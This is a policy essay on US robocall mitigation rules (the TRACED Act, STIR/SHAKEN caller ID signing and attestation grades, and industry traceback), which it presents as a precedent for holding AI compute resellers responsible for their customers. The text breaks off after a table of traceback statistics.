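# Robocall mitigation duties as a precedent for making compute resellers answer for their customers

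## How phone calls pass between carriers, and who answered for illegal ones before 2019

Robocall mitigation duties have required telephone companies in the United States to keep illegal automated calls off the phone network since 2019. A robocall is a call that is placed by an autodialer or that carries a recorded or artificial voice. Many robocalls are legal, such as those announcing that a school is closed or a prescription is ready. Others are frauds, in which a recording claims to come from the tax authority or Amazon and asks for money. The duties require telephone companies to know something about the customers whose calls they accept, including customers that are themselves telephone companies. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone service, writes and enforces most of the rules. The rules are relevant to companies that rent out computing power for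 artificial intelligence (AI) because those companies also sell through middlemen.

### The path of one call

Decades ago, a single telephone company would carry a long-distance call from end to end. Deregulation split that route among companies that pay each other to carry calls. Voice over internet protocol (VoIP), which sends calls over the internet, then made it cheap to enter the business. *Scam Robocalls* (Saunders and Frascella, 2022), a report for two consumer advocacy groups, describes the resulting trade.

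Suppose a firm in Florida wants to play a recorded pitch for car warranties to a million people. It opens an account with a small VoIP provider, which is called the originating provider because it puts the calls on the network. Such a provider may be one or two people working from home who found the firm through an online advertisement. The firm pays by the length of answered calls. WPR's *Wisconsin joins multi-state lawsuit against telecom provider over scam robocalls* reported that a group of states sued one VoIP provider, Avid Telecom of Arizona, alleging that it billed only for completed calls, typically in increments as short as six seconds. Avid said it complied with the law.

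The small provider has no direct connection to most of the phones its customer wants to reach, so it hands each call to a wholesale carrier, which hands it to a second wholesale carrier, which hands it to the mobile network of the woman whose phone rings. The two wholesalers are intermediate providers, and the mobile network is the terminating provider. The National Consumer Law Center's *Scam Robocalls Tables* (2022) reproduces a sworn statement in which a federal agent, Marcy Ralston, explained that automated equipment at each step looks for the lowest connection cost among the companies with which the carrier already has contracts. This is called least-cost routing. If the warranty firm were in another country, a foreign provider would first pass the call to a US company, known as the gateway provider.

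Money moves in the same direction as the call. The firm pays the small provider, the small provider pays the first wholesaler, and so on, with each company keeping a fraction of a cent. Saunders and Frascella quote a wholesale rate for US mobile phones of less than a penny a minute. Three years later, the National Consumer Law Center (2025) described the same arrangement, in which contracts govern the call's path and providers earn money according to the minutes they carry.

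Carriers further along the route know less about the caller. The originating provider has an account holder, a means of payment and some idea of what the customer ordered. The first wholesaler has a contract with the small provider and a call detail record for every call. The Indiana Attorney General's *Verified Petition to Enforce Civil Investigative Demand* (2022), filed in an investigation of Avid, describes these records as automatic logs of the time, the duration, the calling number and the number called. Saunders and Frascella add that they include the name of the upstream provider, meaning the company one step nearer the caller. The caller's name is not among these details, and the calling number may be false. The second wholesaler receives the call mixed in with ordinary conversations and other firms' legal robocalls. The mobile network that delivers the call knows its own subscriber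 well but knows nothing about the warranty firm that placed it.

A wholesaler can learn a lot about the traffic it carries even if it knows nothing about the caller. North Carolina's attorney general sued Articul8, an intermediate provider, and the complaint described one day on which the company sent more than 17 million calls through a single downstream carrier. People answered about 4.4 million of them, and those calls lasted 11 seconds on average. Nearly every call showed a different caller number, with an average of 1.08 calls per number. According to Saunders and Frascella, a legitimate telemarketer typically uses one number for a whole campaign so that it can track the results.

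In telephony, the "upstream" provider is the buyer, and it pays the downstream provider to take its calls. In its petition, the Indiana Attorney General's office listed 22 of Avid's "upstream voice service provider customers", companies whose suspect calls Avid had accepted. John Spiller, one of the men behind those companies, asked Avid's chief executive for a credit reference, saying he had been paying Avid on credit for almost a year. A rule that requires a carrier to vet its upstream provider therefore requires it to investigate, and if necessary turn away, a paying customer.

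### A duty to connect, and laws aimed at callers

Before 2019 the law gave carriers little reason to refuse illegal calls and some reason not to. The Communications Act of 1934 requires a common carrier, a company that carries communications for the public at large, to provide service on reasonable request, and it forbids unreasonable discrimination among customers. These rules make sense because a telephone is useful for reaching every other telephone, and a carrier free to drop calls could use that freedom against a rival or an unpopular speaker. In 2007 the FCC told carriers that they could not block calls merely to avoid the high fees that some local companies charged for delivering them. It did not adopt rules expressly allowing providers to block certain calls on their own initiative, such as calls showing an unassigned number, until November 2017.

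Wholesale carriers dealt with other providers under negotiated contracts and could decline a provider's traffic over price. Saunders and Frascella point out that they could also decline it because they thought the calls were illegal and therefore too costly. But no general rule required them to check for illegal calls.

Congress aimed its statutes at the people making the calls. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) describes the main ones. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 generally forbids autodialed or prerecorded calls to mobile phones without the recipient's prior consent, and prerecorded advertising calls to home landlines without written consent. It also led to the National Do Not Call Registry of 2003. The Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 forbids spoofing (displaying a false caller number) in order to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully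 obtain something of value, so a doctor calling from a personal phone may still legally display the office number.

The one partial exception to the focus on callers was the Telemarketing Sales Rule of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. The rule also covers anyone who gives a telemarketer substantial help while knowing, or deliberately avoiding knowing, that the telemarketer is breaking it. But the FTC has no authority over common carriers when they act as common carriers, so this provision was of limited use against the companies in the call path.

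### Why pursuing callers failed

Robocalls are cheap to deliver. If carriers had charged a full penny a minute on the Articul8 day and rounded each 11-second call up to 12 seconds, the 4.4 million answered calls would have come to 880,000 minutes, or $8,800. The 12 million or more unanswered calls would have cost nothing to deliver if carriers billed only for completed ones. The FTC put the median loss to a phone scam in 2021 at $1,200, so eight victims would have covered the wholesale bill for the whole day. The caller presumably paid its own provider more than the wholesale price, but the conclusion holds even with a large markup. Saunders and Frascella similarly estimate, by another route, that one successful fraud out of half a million robocalls more than pays for a campaign. Fines do little to change this, because the government seldom imposes them and almost never collects them.

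Spoofing made callers hard to find. When a caller displays a false number, victims can't identify the caller by reporting it, investigators can't do so by looking up its owner, and a phone app that blocks it doesn't stop the caller. Some callers also rent large blocks of real numbers and use a new one for every call.

Many of the callers whom investigators could find were abroad, beyond the reach of US law enforcement. Estimates of the foreign share vary, partly because they count different things. The Congressional Research Service reports that about 90% of all robocalls, legal and illegal, seem to start inside the United States, but cites research finding that a significant proportion of the illegal ones, perhaps most, start overseas. Saunders and Frascella estimate that about half of the callers who impersonate businesses and government agencies are abroad. Representative Gary Palmer opened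 the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's hearing *Stopping Illegal Robocalls and Robotexts* (2025) by saying that a majority of illegal robocalls and robotexts come from overseas, where US law enforcement has no jurisdiction. Even on the lowest of these figures, prosecuting callers leaves a large part of the problem unaddressed.

Fox News' *The FCC has fined robocallers $208 million* reported, based on a records request by the *Wall Street Journal*, that since 2015 the FCC had ordered violators of the telemarketing law to pay $208.4 million and had collected $6,790, or about one dollar in every 30,000. The total included a record $120 million penalty against one man for nearly 100 million calls in three months. The FTC did better, collecting $121 million out of $1.5 billion, or only 8%, according to Techdirt's *Just $6,790 Of $208 Million In Robocall Fines Have Been Collected* (2019).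 Robocalling companies tended to dissolve before anyone could collect the fines.

Part of the trouble was that the FCC cannot go to court to collect a fine. It must refer the case to the Department of Justice, which often cannot find the defendant or has more pressing work. The Congressional Research Service counts nine such referrals between January 2018 and November 2023, two of which the department actively pursued. The department can succeed when the defendant lives in the United States and has money. In 2024 it recovered $9.9 million from an Idaho resident over thousands of spoofed calls. That year it also obtained a $10 million penalty against a company that had facilitated billions of calls, but suspended payment because the company could not pay.

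Meanwhile, people protected themselves by not picking up. Saunders and Frascella report that by 2022, 70% of Americans did not answer calls from numbers they did not recognise. This also made it harder for legitimate callers to reach them, and one hospital complained that it persistently failed to reach its patients.

### Making the carrier answer

Legal scholars had a framework for this kind of failure long before robocalls. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should penalise people who neither commit a wrong nor chiefly profit from it but could prevent it. He gave the name gatekeeper liability to the case where they can disrupt the wrong by withholding their cooperation. He had in mind mainly lawyers and accountants, whose signatures a fraudulent company needs. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, sets out the four conditions under which Kraakman thought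 such liability proper:

- the misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoer deters it;
- gatekeepers lack sufficient private incentives to stop it;
- gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer prefers and whatever other suppliers the wrongdoer might turn to;
- legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

Illegal robocalls very clearly met the condition about failed penalties, and they also met the one about private incentives, at least at the caller's end of the path. A small provider earns money on every answered call, while the loss falls on another company's subscriber. Terminating providers have more reason to block illegal calls, and do try to, because the annoyed subscribers are their own. In *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, which is about banks and law firms, Tuch (2017) notes that gatekeepers depend financially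 on the clients they are supposed to watch. The Avid messages illustrate this problem. In June 2020, days after eight states had sued Spiller over robocalls, he told Avid's chief executive that he would move his traffic to a new company if the FCC shut the old one. According to the Indiana Attorney General's filing, the chief executive replied "good to know" and asked to hear when the move would happen.

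That exchange also shows why reliable prevention is the hard condition. If one small provider turns a caller away, the caller finds another or sets one up. Saunders and Frascella describe providers that change their names after being caught and continue operating. A duty on originating providers alone would therefore bind only the honest ones. The big networks that deliver the calls are few and solvent, and callers cannot avoid them, but they see each call last and know least about where it came from. One way to address this is to put duties on every carrier in between, because a dishonest originating provider needs a wholesaler to carry its traffic, and that wholesaler has something to lose. Whether this works depends on how many careless wholesalers remain.

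Kraakman also distinguished between gatekeepers who act as bouncers and those who act as chaperones. A bouncer refuses people who fail a simple test, while a chaperone has a long, close relationship with the client and can watch for subtler trouble. An originating provider could in principle be a chaperone to a dialing firm, but a wholesaler two steps away can hardly be more than a bouncer. It has to rely on tests that can be checked against a call detail record or a public list. These tests keep detection costs low, since carriers already hold the records for billing, but they limit what carriers can detect.

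The main objection to gatekeeper liability is that it makes gatekeepers too cautious. Hamdani (2002) makes this argument about internet service providers in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs*, using the example of Yale University, which Metallica sued because students were swapping music over its network. If Yale must pay for every infringement, it bears the full legal risk of letting students use a file-sharing service but only part of the loss from cutting them off, because most of the benefit of lawful use goes to the students. It will therefore block too much lawful use. The same argument can be made about phone carriers. A carrier earns less than a cent on a one-minute call reminding a patient of an appointment, which may matter a great deal to the patient. If the carrier faced a heavy penalty for carrying illegal calls, it would find it cheaper to drop the reminder service than to investigate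 it.

Lichtman and Posner (2004), in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, rejected this objection. Where wrongdoers are almost impossible to trace, or cannot pay for the harm even if traced, they regard liability for a nearby party who could have helped as the normal legal response, and they see no reason to exempt internet companies. They also think the objection misdescribes the problem, because every seller in a competitive market captures less than the full value of what it sells. In their view, internet subscribers are special because each one also benefits other people, and the remedy for that is a subsidy to keep marginal subscribers online rather than an exemption from liability.

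This is a good answer to a rise in price, but a weaker one for a clinic whose provider has refused its calls outright, since subsidizing the clinic does not lower the provider's legal risk. Hamdani did not conclude that intermediaries should be exempt from liability. He held that the danger varies by market, and that the central issue is how well the intermediary can tell lawful use from unlawful. Where a provider's incentives differ greatly from its users', he suggested that the state should set the level of monitoring, by regulation or through a negligence standard, rather than leave the choice to a company that fears liability. Congress and the FCC have leaned that way since the TRACED Act of December 2019, which shifted the focus of federal policy to the carriers.

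A compute reseller is in roughly the same position as a small VoIP provider. It buys or rents AI computing capacity (time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models) from a larger supplier and rents it to its own customers. The supplier has a contract with the reseller and a record of how much capacity the reseller uses, but it may not know who is using the chips or for what, and it could lose the reseller's business by asking too many questions. US officials have proposed customer checks for rented computing power since 2021, but a check that identifies only the reseller would miss the person using the chips. This raises the question of whether the supplier should answer for its customer's customers, and what it would need to see to do so without turning lawful users away.

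## 2019–2021: The TRACED Act and the signing of caller ID

The Pallone-Thune Telephone Robocall Abuse Criminal Enforcement and Deterrence (TRACED) Act became law on December 30, 2019, after near-unanimous votes in both houses of Congress. Its main requirement for telephone companies was that they digitally sign the calls they put on the network, so that the company delivering a call could check whether the displayed number was genuine. If signing worked, it would end most spoofing. It would also identify a responsible company for each call from the start, so investigators would not have to search one carrier's records after another.

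### What Congress ordered

The signing requirement is in section 4 of the Act. Part of the US phone network runs on internet protocol (IP), and the rest runs on older switching equipment that cannot carry a signature, so Congress set two requirements. Providers had 18 months to adopt STIR/SHAKEN, a set of technical standards the industry had already written, on the IP parts of their networks. On the older parts, they only had to take "reasonable measures" toward an effective form of authentication. The Cloud Communications Alliance's *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN* explains that a provider can meet this second requirement by upgrading to IP or by certifying that it is involved in developing a solution for older equipment.

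The FCC had already proposed to require signing if the major carriers did not adopt it voluntarily by the end of 2019. In its first signing order, issued in March 2020, the FCC (2020) acted on both that proposal and the Act by requiring signing by June 30, 2021.

Section 4 also required the FCC to assess the burdens of signing, grant delays for "undue hardship", and review those delays every year. Every three years, the FCC must assess how well the technology works and decide whether to revise or replace it. Congress also wanted to protect carriers from liability for blocking calls by mistake and to give the blocked callers redress, which loosened carriers' old duty to connect calls. Section 6 required the FCC to consider tighter rules on access to telephone numbers, including a duty on providers to know the customers who receive them. Under another provision, the FCC chose a single industry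 consortium to trace suspect calls.

The Act mostly required providers to install a system for signing caller ID. That system depended on what each provider knew about its customers and would report honestly. The Act did not make a provider liable merely because a customer's calls were illegal.

*Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), an FCC notice proposing stricter signing rules, gives the history of the extensions to the deadline for signing calls. In 2020 the FCC gave providers with 100,000 or fewer subscriber lines until June 30, 2023, because they served few subscribers and signing would be expensive relative to their revenue. But a two-person VoIP company that carries millions of robocalls has very few subscriber lines, so the extension covered the kind of provider that illegal callers used. In December 2021 the FCC shortened the extension by a year, to June 30, 2022, for small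 providers without their own network facilities, because it had found that they were likely to be a source of illegal robocalls.

The 2021 deadline applied to originating and terminating providers, and the FCC later added the companies between them. Its May 2022 order covered gateway providers, and its March 2023 order covered the first intermediate provider to receive an unsigned call from an originating provider.

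Two hardship extensions have no end date. One is for small satellite providers, and only nine companies have claimed it. The other is for providers that cannot obtain the credential needed for signing. In its annual review of December 2025, the FCC (2025) kept the credential extension, but its staff found that none of the 338 filings that relied on it explained in adequate detail why it applied. In most of them, the company had instead claimed a different exemption, for resellers with no network equipment on which to install the signing system. The FCC has since proposed to repeal the credential extension.

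### How a call carries a signature

Suppose a dental clinic calls a patient's mobile phone over an IP network. The clinic's provider starts the call by sending the next network an invitation, a short block of text that requests a connection and lists the calling and called numbers. If invitations aren't signed, any carrier or caller with the right equipment can enter a false calling number.

With STIR/SHAKEN, the clinic's provider first builds a token called a PASSporT. The token contains both phone numbers, the time, a code for the part of the provider's network or customer base the call came from, and an attestation, which is a grade of A, B or C. The provider then computes a signature from the token's contents and its own private key, a secret number that no other company holds. It puts the token, the signature and the web address of its certificate in the invitation's Identity header.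 The certificate is a public file that names the provider and contains its public key, a second number mathematically paired with the private one.

The invitation passes through one or two wholesalers to the patient's mobile network, which downloads the certificate, confirms that an approved authority issued it, and uses the public key to test the signature against the token. The test fails if someone has changed a digit of the calling number or turned a B into an A. If the test succeeds, the mobile network can tell which company signed the call and what that company claimed about it. Its software can use this information when deciding whether to block the call or label it as spam. The standards do not prescribe what to do with a call that fails.

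The provider signs the PASSporT token but does not encrypt it, so every carrier on the route can read the numbers and the grade. Many descriptions of the system, including the FCC's 2026 notice, mistakenly say that the provider encrypts the token and the terminating provider decrypts it. The standard, written by the Alliance for Telecommunications Industry Solutions (ATIS), an industry standards body, refers to digital signatures. The signature prevents anyone from altering the token unnoticed and the signer from later denying that it signed. Because the token is readable, a wholesaler can also see which company signed each call that a customer sends it and notice if one signer keeps turning up in complaints.

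### The three grades

A provider may give a call an A only if it put the call on the IP network, has a direct relationship with a customer it can identify, and has verified that the customer is entitled to use the calling number. The Ohio clinic's calls get an A if its provider also assigned it the number.

Suppose the clinic keeps that number with its old phone company but places its reminder calls through a cheaper provider. The cheaper provider knows the clinic and bills it, but it did not assign the number and has not checked who did. It should give the call a B because it can vouch only for the customer, even though the call is legitimate and the clinic is displaying its own number.

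A C means that the signer does not know who the caller is or whether the caller has a right to use the number. Suppose a call center in Manila makes calls for a US retailer and displays the retailer's US number. The foreign provider sends a call unsigned to a US gateway provider, which has no relationship with the call center. If the gateway provider passes the call on in IP form, it must sign the call, and it gives a C. The signature at least records where the call entered the country.

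Resellers are harder to fit into this scheme. A reseller sells phone service under its own brand but uses a larger provider's equipment, and the larger provider signs the calls. According to ATIS guidance that the FCC quotes, the larger provider in most cases knows only the reseller, and extra layers of resale can hide the caller further. The larger provider therefore grades the call on what it knows about the reseller. In 2024 the FCC encouraged resellers to give their larger providers enough information to choose the right grade, but did not require it.

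### Who is allowed to sign

A signature is useful only if the terminating provider has reason to trust the company that signed the call. Three kinds of organisation establish that trust. The Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), an industry body, sets the rules. The Policy Administrator, iconectiv, applies them and issues each approved provider a Service Provider Code (SPC) token, which is separate from the PASSporT in each call. The provider takes its SPC token to one of 11 approved Certification Authorities, which issues the certificate. Certificates expire and renewing them requires a valid SPC token, so a provider without one eventually loses the ability to sign.

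An applicant for an SPC token needs a current revenue form on file with the FCC, a company number from an industry registry, and a certification in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database, the public register of providers. The FCC notes that none of these requirements involves evaluating whether the applicant is a legitimate business. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025) counted 1,840 authorised providers, a record at the time. TransNexus, which sells call-signing software and has published monthly figures since 2021, attributed the rise to an FCC rule requiring providers to sign with their own certificates. Under that rule, adopted in November 2024, a provider may hire another company to do the technical work of signing but must choose the grades itself.

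The Governance Authority can revoke the SPC token of a provider that breaks the rules, but it seldom has. It told FCC staff that it had permanently revoked tokens on its own initiative only from providers that failed to pay fees or supply revenue data. It also revoked tokens after FCC enforcement actions. In other cases it pressed providers about improper grades, and they fixed the problem before revocation or won reinstatement afterwards. No Certification Authority appears to have lost its approval for misconduct.

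After the FCC struck a large number of providers from the Robocall Mitigation Database, the Governance Authority (STI-GA, 2026) reviewed its own list, identified only 52 providers for possible removal and removed a few of them. It gave one reason why removals are not automatic, which is that a provider may let one database filing lapse because it has another, perhaps under an affiliate's name. This is reasonable for an honest company that has merged or reorganised, but a dishonest one could also keep several filings, and checking names against a list would not tell them apart.

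In 2020 the FCC decided not to intervene in this system because it did not yet know what problems would arise. By 2026 it thought the Governance Authority might be "too forgiving".

### What a signature does not prove

An A grade means that the caller is entitled to use the number, not that the call is legal. The Florida firm that sells car warranties through recorded calls might rent ten thousand numbers from its VoIP provider. If the provider has checked the firm's identity, every call from those numbers deserves an A under the standard, even if none of the recipients agreed to be called. The signature helps investigators by identifying the provider, but it does not protect the person answering the phone.

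The designers of the standard expected reputation to fill this gap. Terminating providers would learn which signers sent bad traffic and treat their calls with suspicion, giving each signer a reason to be careful. TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025* reports that many of the suspected illegal calls the industry consortium traced that year carried signatures that should not be trusted. TransNexus recommends judging a call by who signed it rather than by whether it was signed.

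Providers also give grades that the standard does not allow. In the best-known case, the FCC found in 2024 that Lingo Telecom had given an A to 3,978 spoofed robocalls that played an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice. Lingo had relied on its customer's general assurance that the customer was entitled to the numbers it used. The standard left room for this, because it says "ultimately it is up to service provider policy to decide" what counts as a legitimate right to a number, and adds only that the provider's reputation may depend on how careful it is.

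An A is clearly false on a call from an invalid number, because nobody can be entitled to a number that does not exist. Transaction Network Services (TNS), which sells call-analysis software, told the FCC that in the first half of 2025 certain large carriers gave an A to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, and that smaller carriers did so for 57%. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had an A or a B. This result is harder to interpret, because a carrier that gives a B is not vouching for the number, and B may have been the correct grade for some of those calls.

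The grades do contain some information. For providers using TransNexus' software, *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (TransNexus, 2026) gives the share of calls that arrived with each grade and the share of calls at each grade that TransNexus identified as robocalls. The last column of the table is the product of these two shares.

| Grade | Share of all calls received | Robocalls among calls with this grade | Share of all graded robocalls |
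|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% | about 39% |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% | about 16% |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% | about 45% |

A call with a C was almost five times as likely to be a robocall as a call with an A. But providers give so many more As that about two in five graded robocalls had an A. These figures include legal robocalls and cover only TransNexus' customers. In October 2025, Numeracle, a company that sells caller identity verification, told the FCC that 48% of illegal calls had an A.

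Another statistic has had more influence and is easier to misread. TransUnion, a credit bureau that also sells caller ID services, told the FCC that the ten most prolific generators of robocalls had given an A to 89.4% of their calls. The number comes from TransNexus' September 2025 statistics, which ranked signers by the percentage of their signed calls that were robocalls, so these ten did not necessarily send the most robocalls. The 89.4% also covers all the calls they signed, including any ordinary ones, so the percentage for their robocalls alone may differ.

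The figure also varies a lot. It was 98.6% in July 2026, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2026* (2026), and 71% a month later. The group has only ten companies, so a change in one company's habits can move the figure. In September 2025, As made up about 72% of all the graded calls that TransNexus' customers received, so the ten worst signers clearly gave As more often than average. In August 2026 the share was about 71% both for all signers and for the worst ten, so a terminating provider could not have picked out the worst signers that month by how often they gave an A.

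### Calls that lose their signatures

The signature travels in the Identity header of an IP call invitation. If any carrier on the route passes the call over an older, non-IP link, the header is lost and the next IP carrier receives the call unsigned. A call from the clinic can therefore reach the patient's network without a signature even if the clinic's provider did everything correctly.

TransNexus found that 49% of calls reached its customers with a signature in October 2024 and only 38% in September 2025, which it attributed partly to non-IP links. When the FCC published its proposals in May 2026, it cited this fall as a sign that the problem might be getting worse. The share had already risen to 44.4% in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*, and it reached 54.8% in August 2026, the highest TransNexus has recorded. Even so, nearly half of the calls arrived unsigned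 more than five years after the main deadline.

Signing is weakest outside the largest carriers' networks. TNS's *SIM Boxing and Other Evolving Tactics Exploit Non-IP Traffic* (2025) reports that 84% of traffic between the largest carriers was signed in the first half of 2025, compared with 21% of calls from other carriers. ZipDX, a conferencing company that campaigns against robocalls, reported that the originating provider had signed the call in about 65% of tracebacks. The FCC takes the remaining 35% as a hint that some providers do not sign at all, although a signed call that lost its signature on the way could look the same.

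Some of the loss may be deliberate. TransNexus suspects that some providers choose non-IP routes to "launder their identity" from the calls they signed, and a group of trade associations led by ACA International, which represents debt collectors, told the FCC that scammers do this to avoid blocking. Neither gave a figure for how often it happens. Least-cost routing would also cause some of the loss without any bad intent, because the cheapest link may not use IP.

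In April 2025 the FCC proposed to give non-IP networks two years to upgrade or adopt an authentication method that works on older equipment. In May 2026 it proposed to bar providers from deliberately choosing a non-IP route when they could use one that preserves the signature. Under the same proposals, intermediate and terminating providers would have to block unsigned IP calls that display a US number, except public safety calls and calls arriving at a gateway from abroad. Intermediate providers would also have to sign every unsigned call that they receive over a non-IP link and pass on in IP form. These calls would get only a C-level attestation, but it would show where the original signature was lost.

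The FCC saw that if carriers refuse unsigned IP calls, a dishonest provider can stop using IP connections and hand over its calls on older lines, which the blocking rule does not cover. Two trade groups, INCOMPAS and CCA (2025), want the FCC to address the underlying cause by setting a framework for IP connections between carriers. They think signing cannot be effective without one.

### The second triennial report and the 2026 proposals

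In its first three-yearly review of caller ID signing, in December 2022, the FCC chose to assess how well the system authenticates caller numbers, not whether it reduces illegal calls. This was a narrow test, since almost nobody doubted the mathematics behind the signatures. The FCC found the system effective as designed, provided that companies applied the standards properly.

In September 2025, the FCC asked the public whether it should use a different standard for the second assessment, according to Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2025). Eight filers responded that non-IP links undermine the system, and five said that improper A grades do, according to a count in TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*. The VON Coalition, a trade group for internet telephony, called signing an important tool "among many" in its *Comments of the Voice on the Net Coalition* (2025).

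In its second triennial report, issued in December 2025, the FCC found that signatures help with tracing and give call-analysis software useful information, but it also acknowledged the improper grades. It warned that trust breaks down when some providers apply the system inconsistently or incorrectly, and that false grades can lead the software to block or label the wrong calls. Improper grades therefore harm honest callers, such as a clinic whose own A may be trusted less, as well as the people who receive signed scam calls.

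Five months later the FCC proposed to write the three grades into its own rules. A provider could claim to know its customer only if it had met the FCC's separate duties to vet customers and upstream providers. It could claim to have verified the number only if it had assigned the number itself or the customer presented a delegate certificate, a cryptographic credential from the company that did assign it. A customer's general promise, like the one Lingo accepted, would not be enough. Delegate certificates would let the clinic's cheaper provider give an A honestly, at least where the clinic buys its service through a reseller that assigned the number.

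Providers could not deliberately give too low a grade, either. ZipDX submitted evidence that some do this so that their calls attract less scrutiny. The FCC would also forbid providers to sell higher grades or to lower a customer's grades as punishment, although it asked whether such practices are widespread.

The Governance Authority would have to vet applicants for SPC tokens much more thoroughly, gather information from the traceback consortium and analysis companies, and report its enforcement to the FCC every quarter. The FCC asked whether ten business days would be long enough for it to review evidence of wrongdoing and act.

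Most of the industry positions the FCC cites come from earlier consultations, and only a few respond to the draft. Commenters broadly support policing false grades. Verizon urged the FCC to focus on providers that abuse signing, and Twilio, whose software businesses use to place calls, wanted originating providers to take reasonable steps to verify a caller before giving an A. The American Bankers Association backed the stricter grading rules shortly before the vote. Numeracle doubts that carriers can do the vetting at all, because they are paid by the volume of traffic. ATIS had cautioned in 2025, in the separate debate over non-IP networks, that technical standards "are not a proxy for regulations". Convo, which relays calls for deaf people, worries that its users' calls will receive Cs and that carriers will block them, which would be the over-caution Hamdani predicted.

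The sharpest disagreement is about resellers. The FCC proposed that the company serving the caller directly should choose the grade, even if it owns no network equipment, and that the larger provider should sign the call with that grade. The company serving the caller is the most likely to know them, but the larger provider might have to give an A to a call it knows nothing about, relying on a customer that profits from the call. The FCC raised this objection itself and asked whether the larger provider should keep the final decision.

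The FCC also asked whether each reseller should obtain its own SPC token, which would subject it to the Governance Authority's vetting. ZipDX had said in 2023 that resellers could do this. INCOMPAS replied that many providers' business models would not let them obtain the company number that the token requires. WISPA, a trade group for wireless internet companies, said that ending the exemption for resellers would give them a duty they could not possibly meet. The FCC accepted that a company without equipment cannot install the signing system, but thought it could still decide the grade. The FCC did not settle how this would work when one reseller sells to another and the company serving the caller has no contract with the company that signs.

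## 2020 onward: Tracing suspected calls back to their source

A signature helps investigators only if the provider signed the call truthfully and the signature stays attached along the whole route, so they also use an older method called traceback, which means asking each provider in turn who handed it a suspect call. Each provider can answer from its call detail records, and if they all answer truthfully, investigators can identify the provider that put the call on the network.

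### From a voluntary practice to a legal duty

In the early days of tracing, a government investigator needed a separate subpoena for every provider on a call's route, according to the FCC's *Robocalls and Transmission of Misleading or Inaccurate Caller Identification Information* (2025). Telephone companies can trace calls faster by asking one another. Some began doing so in 2015 as the Industry Traceback Group, which the trade association USTelecom runs. By early 2021 the group had more than forty members, and hundreds of other providers, some foreign, also answered its requests, according to its *Combatting Illegal Robocalls* (2021). Privacy law limits what carriers may disclose about their customers' calls but makes an exception for stopping fraudulent, abusive or unlawful use of the network. The group traces only calls that appear to fit that exception.

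Tracing produced results while it was still voluntary. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the group traced scam calls to three gateway providers, and the FCC and FTC wrote to all three. The FCC said that other carriers "can and should" stop taking traffic from the three if they kept accepting the calls. USTelecom announced that the scam calls had stopped.

A voluntary group cannot force a provider that profits from illegal calls to answer its requests. In the TRACED Act, Congress therefore told the FCC to register a single private consortium for tracebacks and to publish a yearly report naming the providers that refused to take part. Congress also let the FCC use the consortium's information to take enforcement action against those providers. On July 27, 2020, the FCC chose the Industry Traceback Group, the only applicant (*Implementing Section 13(d)*, 2020).

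Since May 2021, FCC rules have required providers to respond to traceback requests in a timely manner. In its May 2022 order, the FCC set a 24-hour limit for gateway providers, which it extended to all other providers from January 8, 2024.

### One traceback, hop by hop

Suppose the Florida firm's recorded pitch for car warranties reaches the voicemail of a woman who uses YouMail, a call-screening app. She flags the message, and YouMail sends the recording and call details to the Industry Traceback Group. The group also gets leads from decoy phone numbers, the companies that help govern it, and businesses that scammers impersonate, which may have to pay a fee. According to the Industry Traceback Group (2025), more than 800 of its 5,014 US tracebacks in 2024 began with a referral from law enforcement.

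The group's staff trace the call only if a credible source reported it, the traffic looks fraudulent, abusive or unlawful, and the case is worth the group's resources. They send a request through a secure website to the woman's mobile network, which finds the call in its records and enters the name of the company that delivered it, the second wholesaler. The second wholesaler gets the same request and names the first wholesaler, which names the small VoIP provider. That provider received the call directly from its customer, so it identifies the warranty firm and reports whether it has warned the firm or cut it off. Providers also enter the call's signature data, which can point to the call's origin sooner.

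*Prepared Testimony of Joshua M. Bercu*, given by the group's executive director at a House hearing in June 2025, says that a process that once took months now takes hours or days, but it gives no average time. The average traceback in 2024 had 4.9 hops, so it would take about five days if every provider used its full 24 hours. Tracebacks can be much faster in an emergency. In May 2025 the West Virginia State Police asked for help with an anonymous threat to a rural high school, and the group identified the originating provider and the calling number within hours, which helped the police establish that the call was not local and clear the school.

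A trace can stop before it reaches the source in several ways. A provider may not answer, or may say that it cannot find the call in its records, which the group has called an emerging tactic. A provider may also name an upstream company that turns out to be an impostor, someone who registered a web domain resembling a real provider's and opened an account under that provider's name. The group now holds the provider that named the impostor or uncooperative company responsible, and refers some of these cases for enforcement. A wholesaler that hasn't verified its customer's identity may therefore be held responsible itself.

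A traceback can also identify the originating provider without identifying who made the calls. In about 7% of completed tracebacks in 2024, providers reported that someone had broken into a customer's phone system or account and used it to make the calls. Such break-ins do happen to ordinary businesses, but a dishonest provider could falsely report one to protect a paying customer.

The group cannot punish anyone, but it refers cases to the FCC, the FTC, the Department of Justice and state attorneys general. The FCC cites tracebacks as evidence when it warns a provider that its traffic appears illegal. Criminal cases are rarer, but USTelecom's *Industry Traceback Group's Work Leads to Federal Conviction of Telemarketing Scammer* reports that a traceback led to the conviction of a man who faced up to 20 years in prison.

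### The yearly figures

The group reports its totals to the FCC each spring. The table gives the figures it submitted in May 2025. "All time" covers the period from the launch of the group's secure website to the end of 2024.

| | 2023 | 2024 | All time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracebacks of suspected illegal robocalls | 3,737 | 3,606 | 17,030 |
| Tracebacks of live scam calls | 607 | 1,408 | not given |
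| Average hops per traceback | 5.9 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Providers identified | 699 | 714 | 2,158 |
| Providers identified for the first time | 270 | 275 | not applicable |
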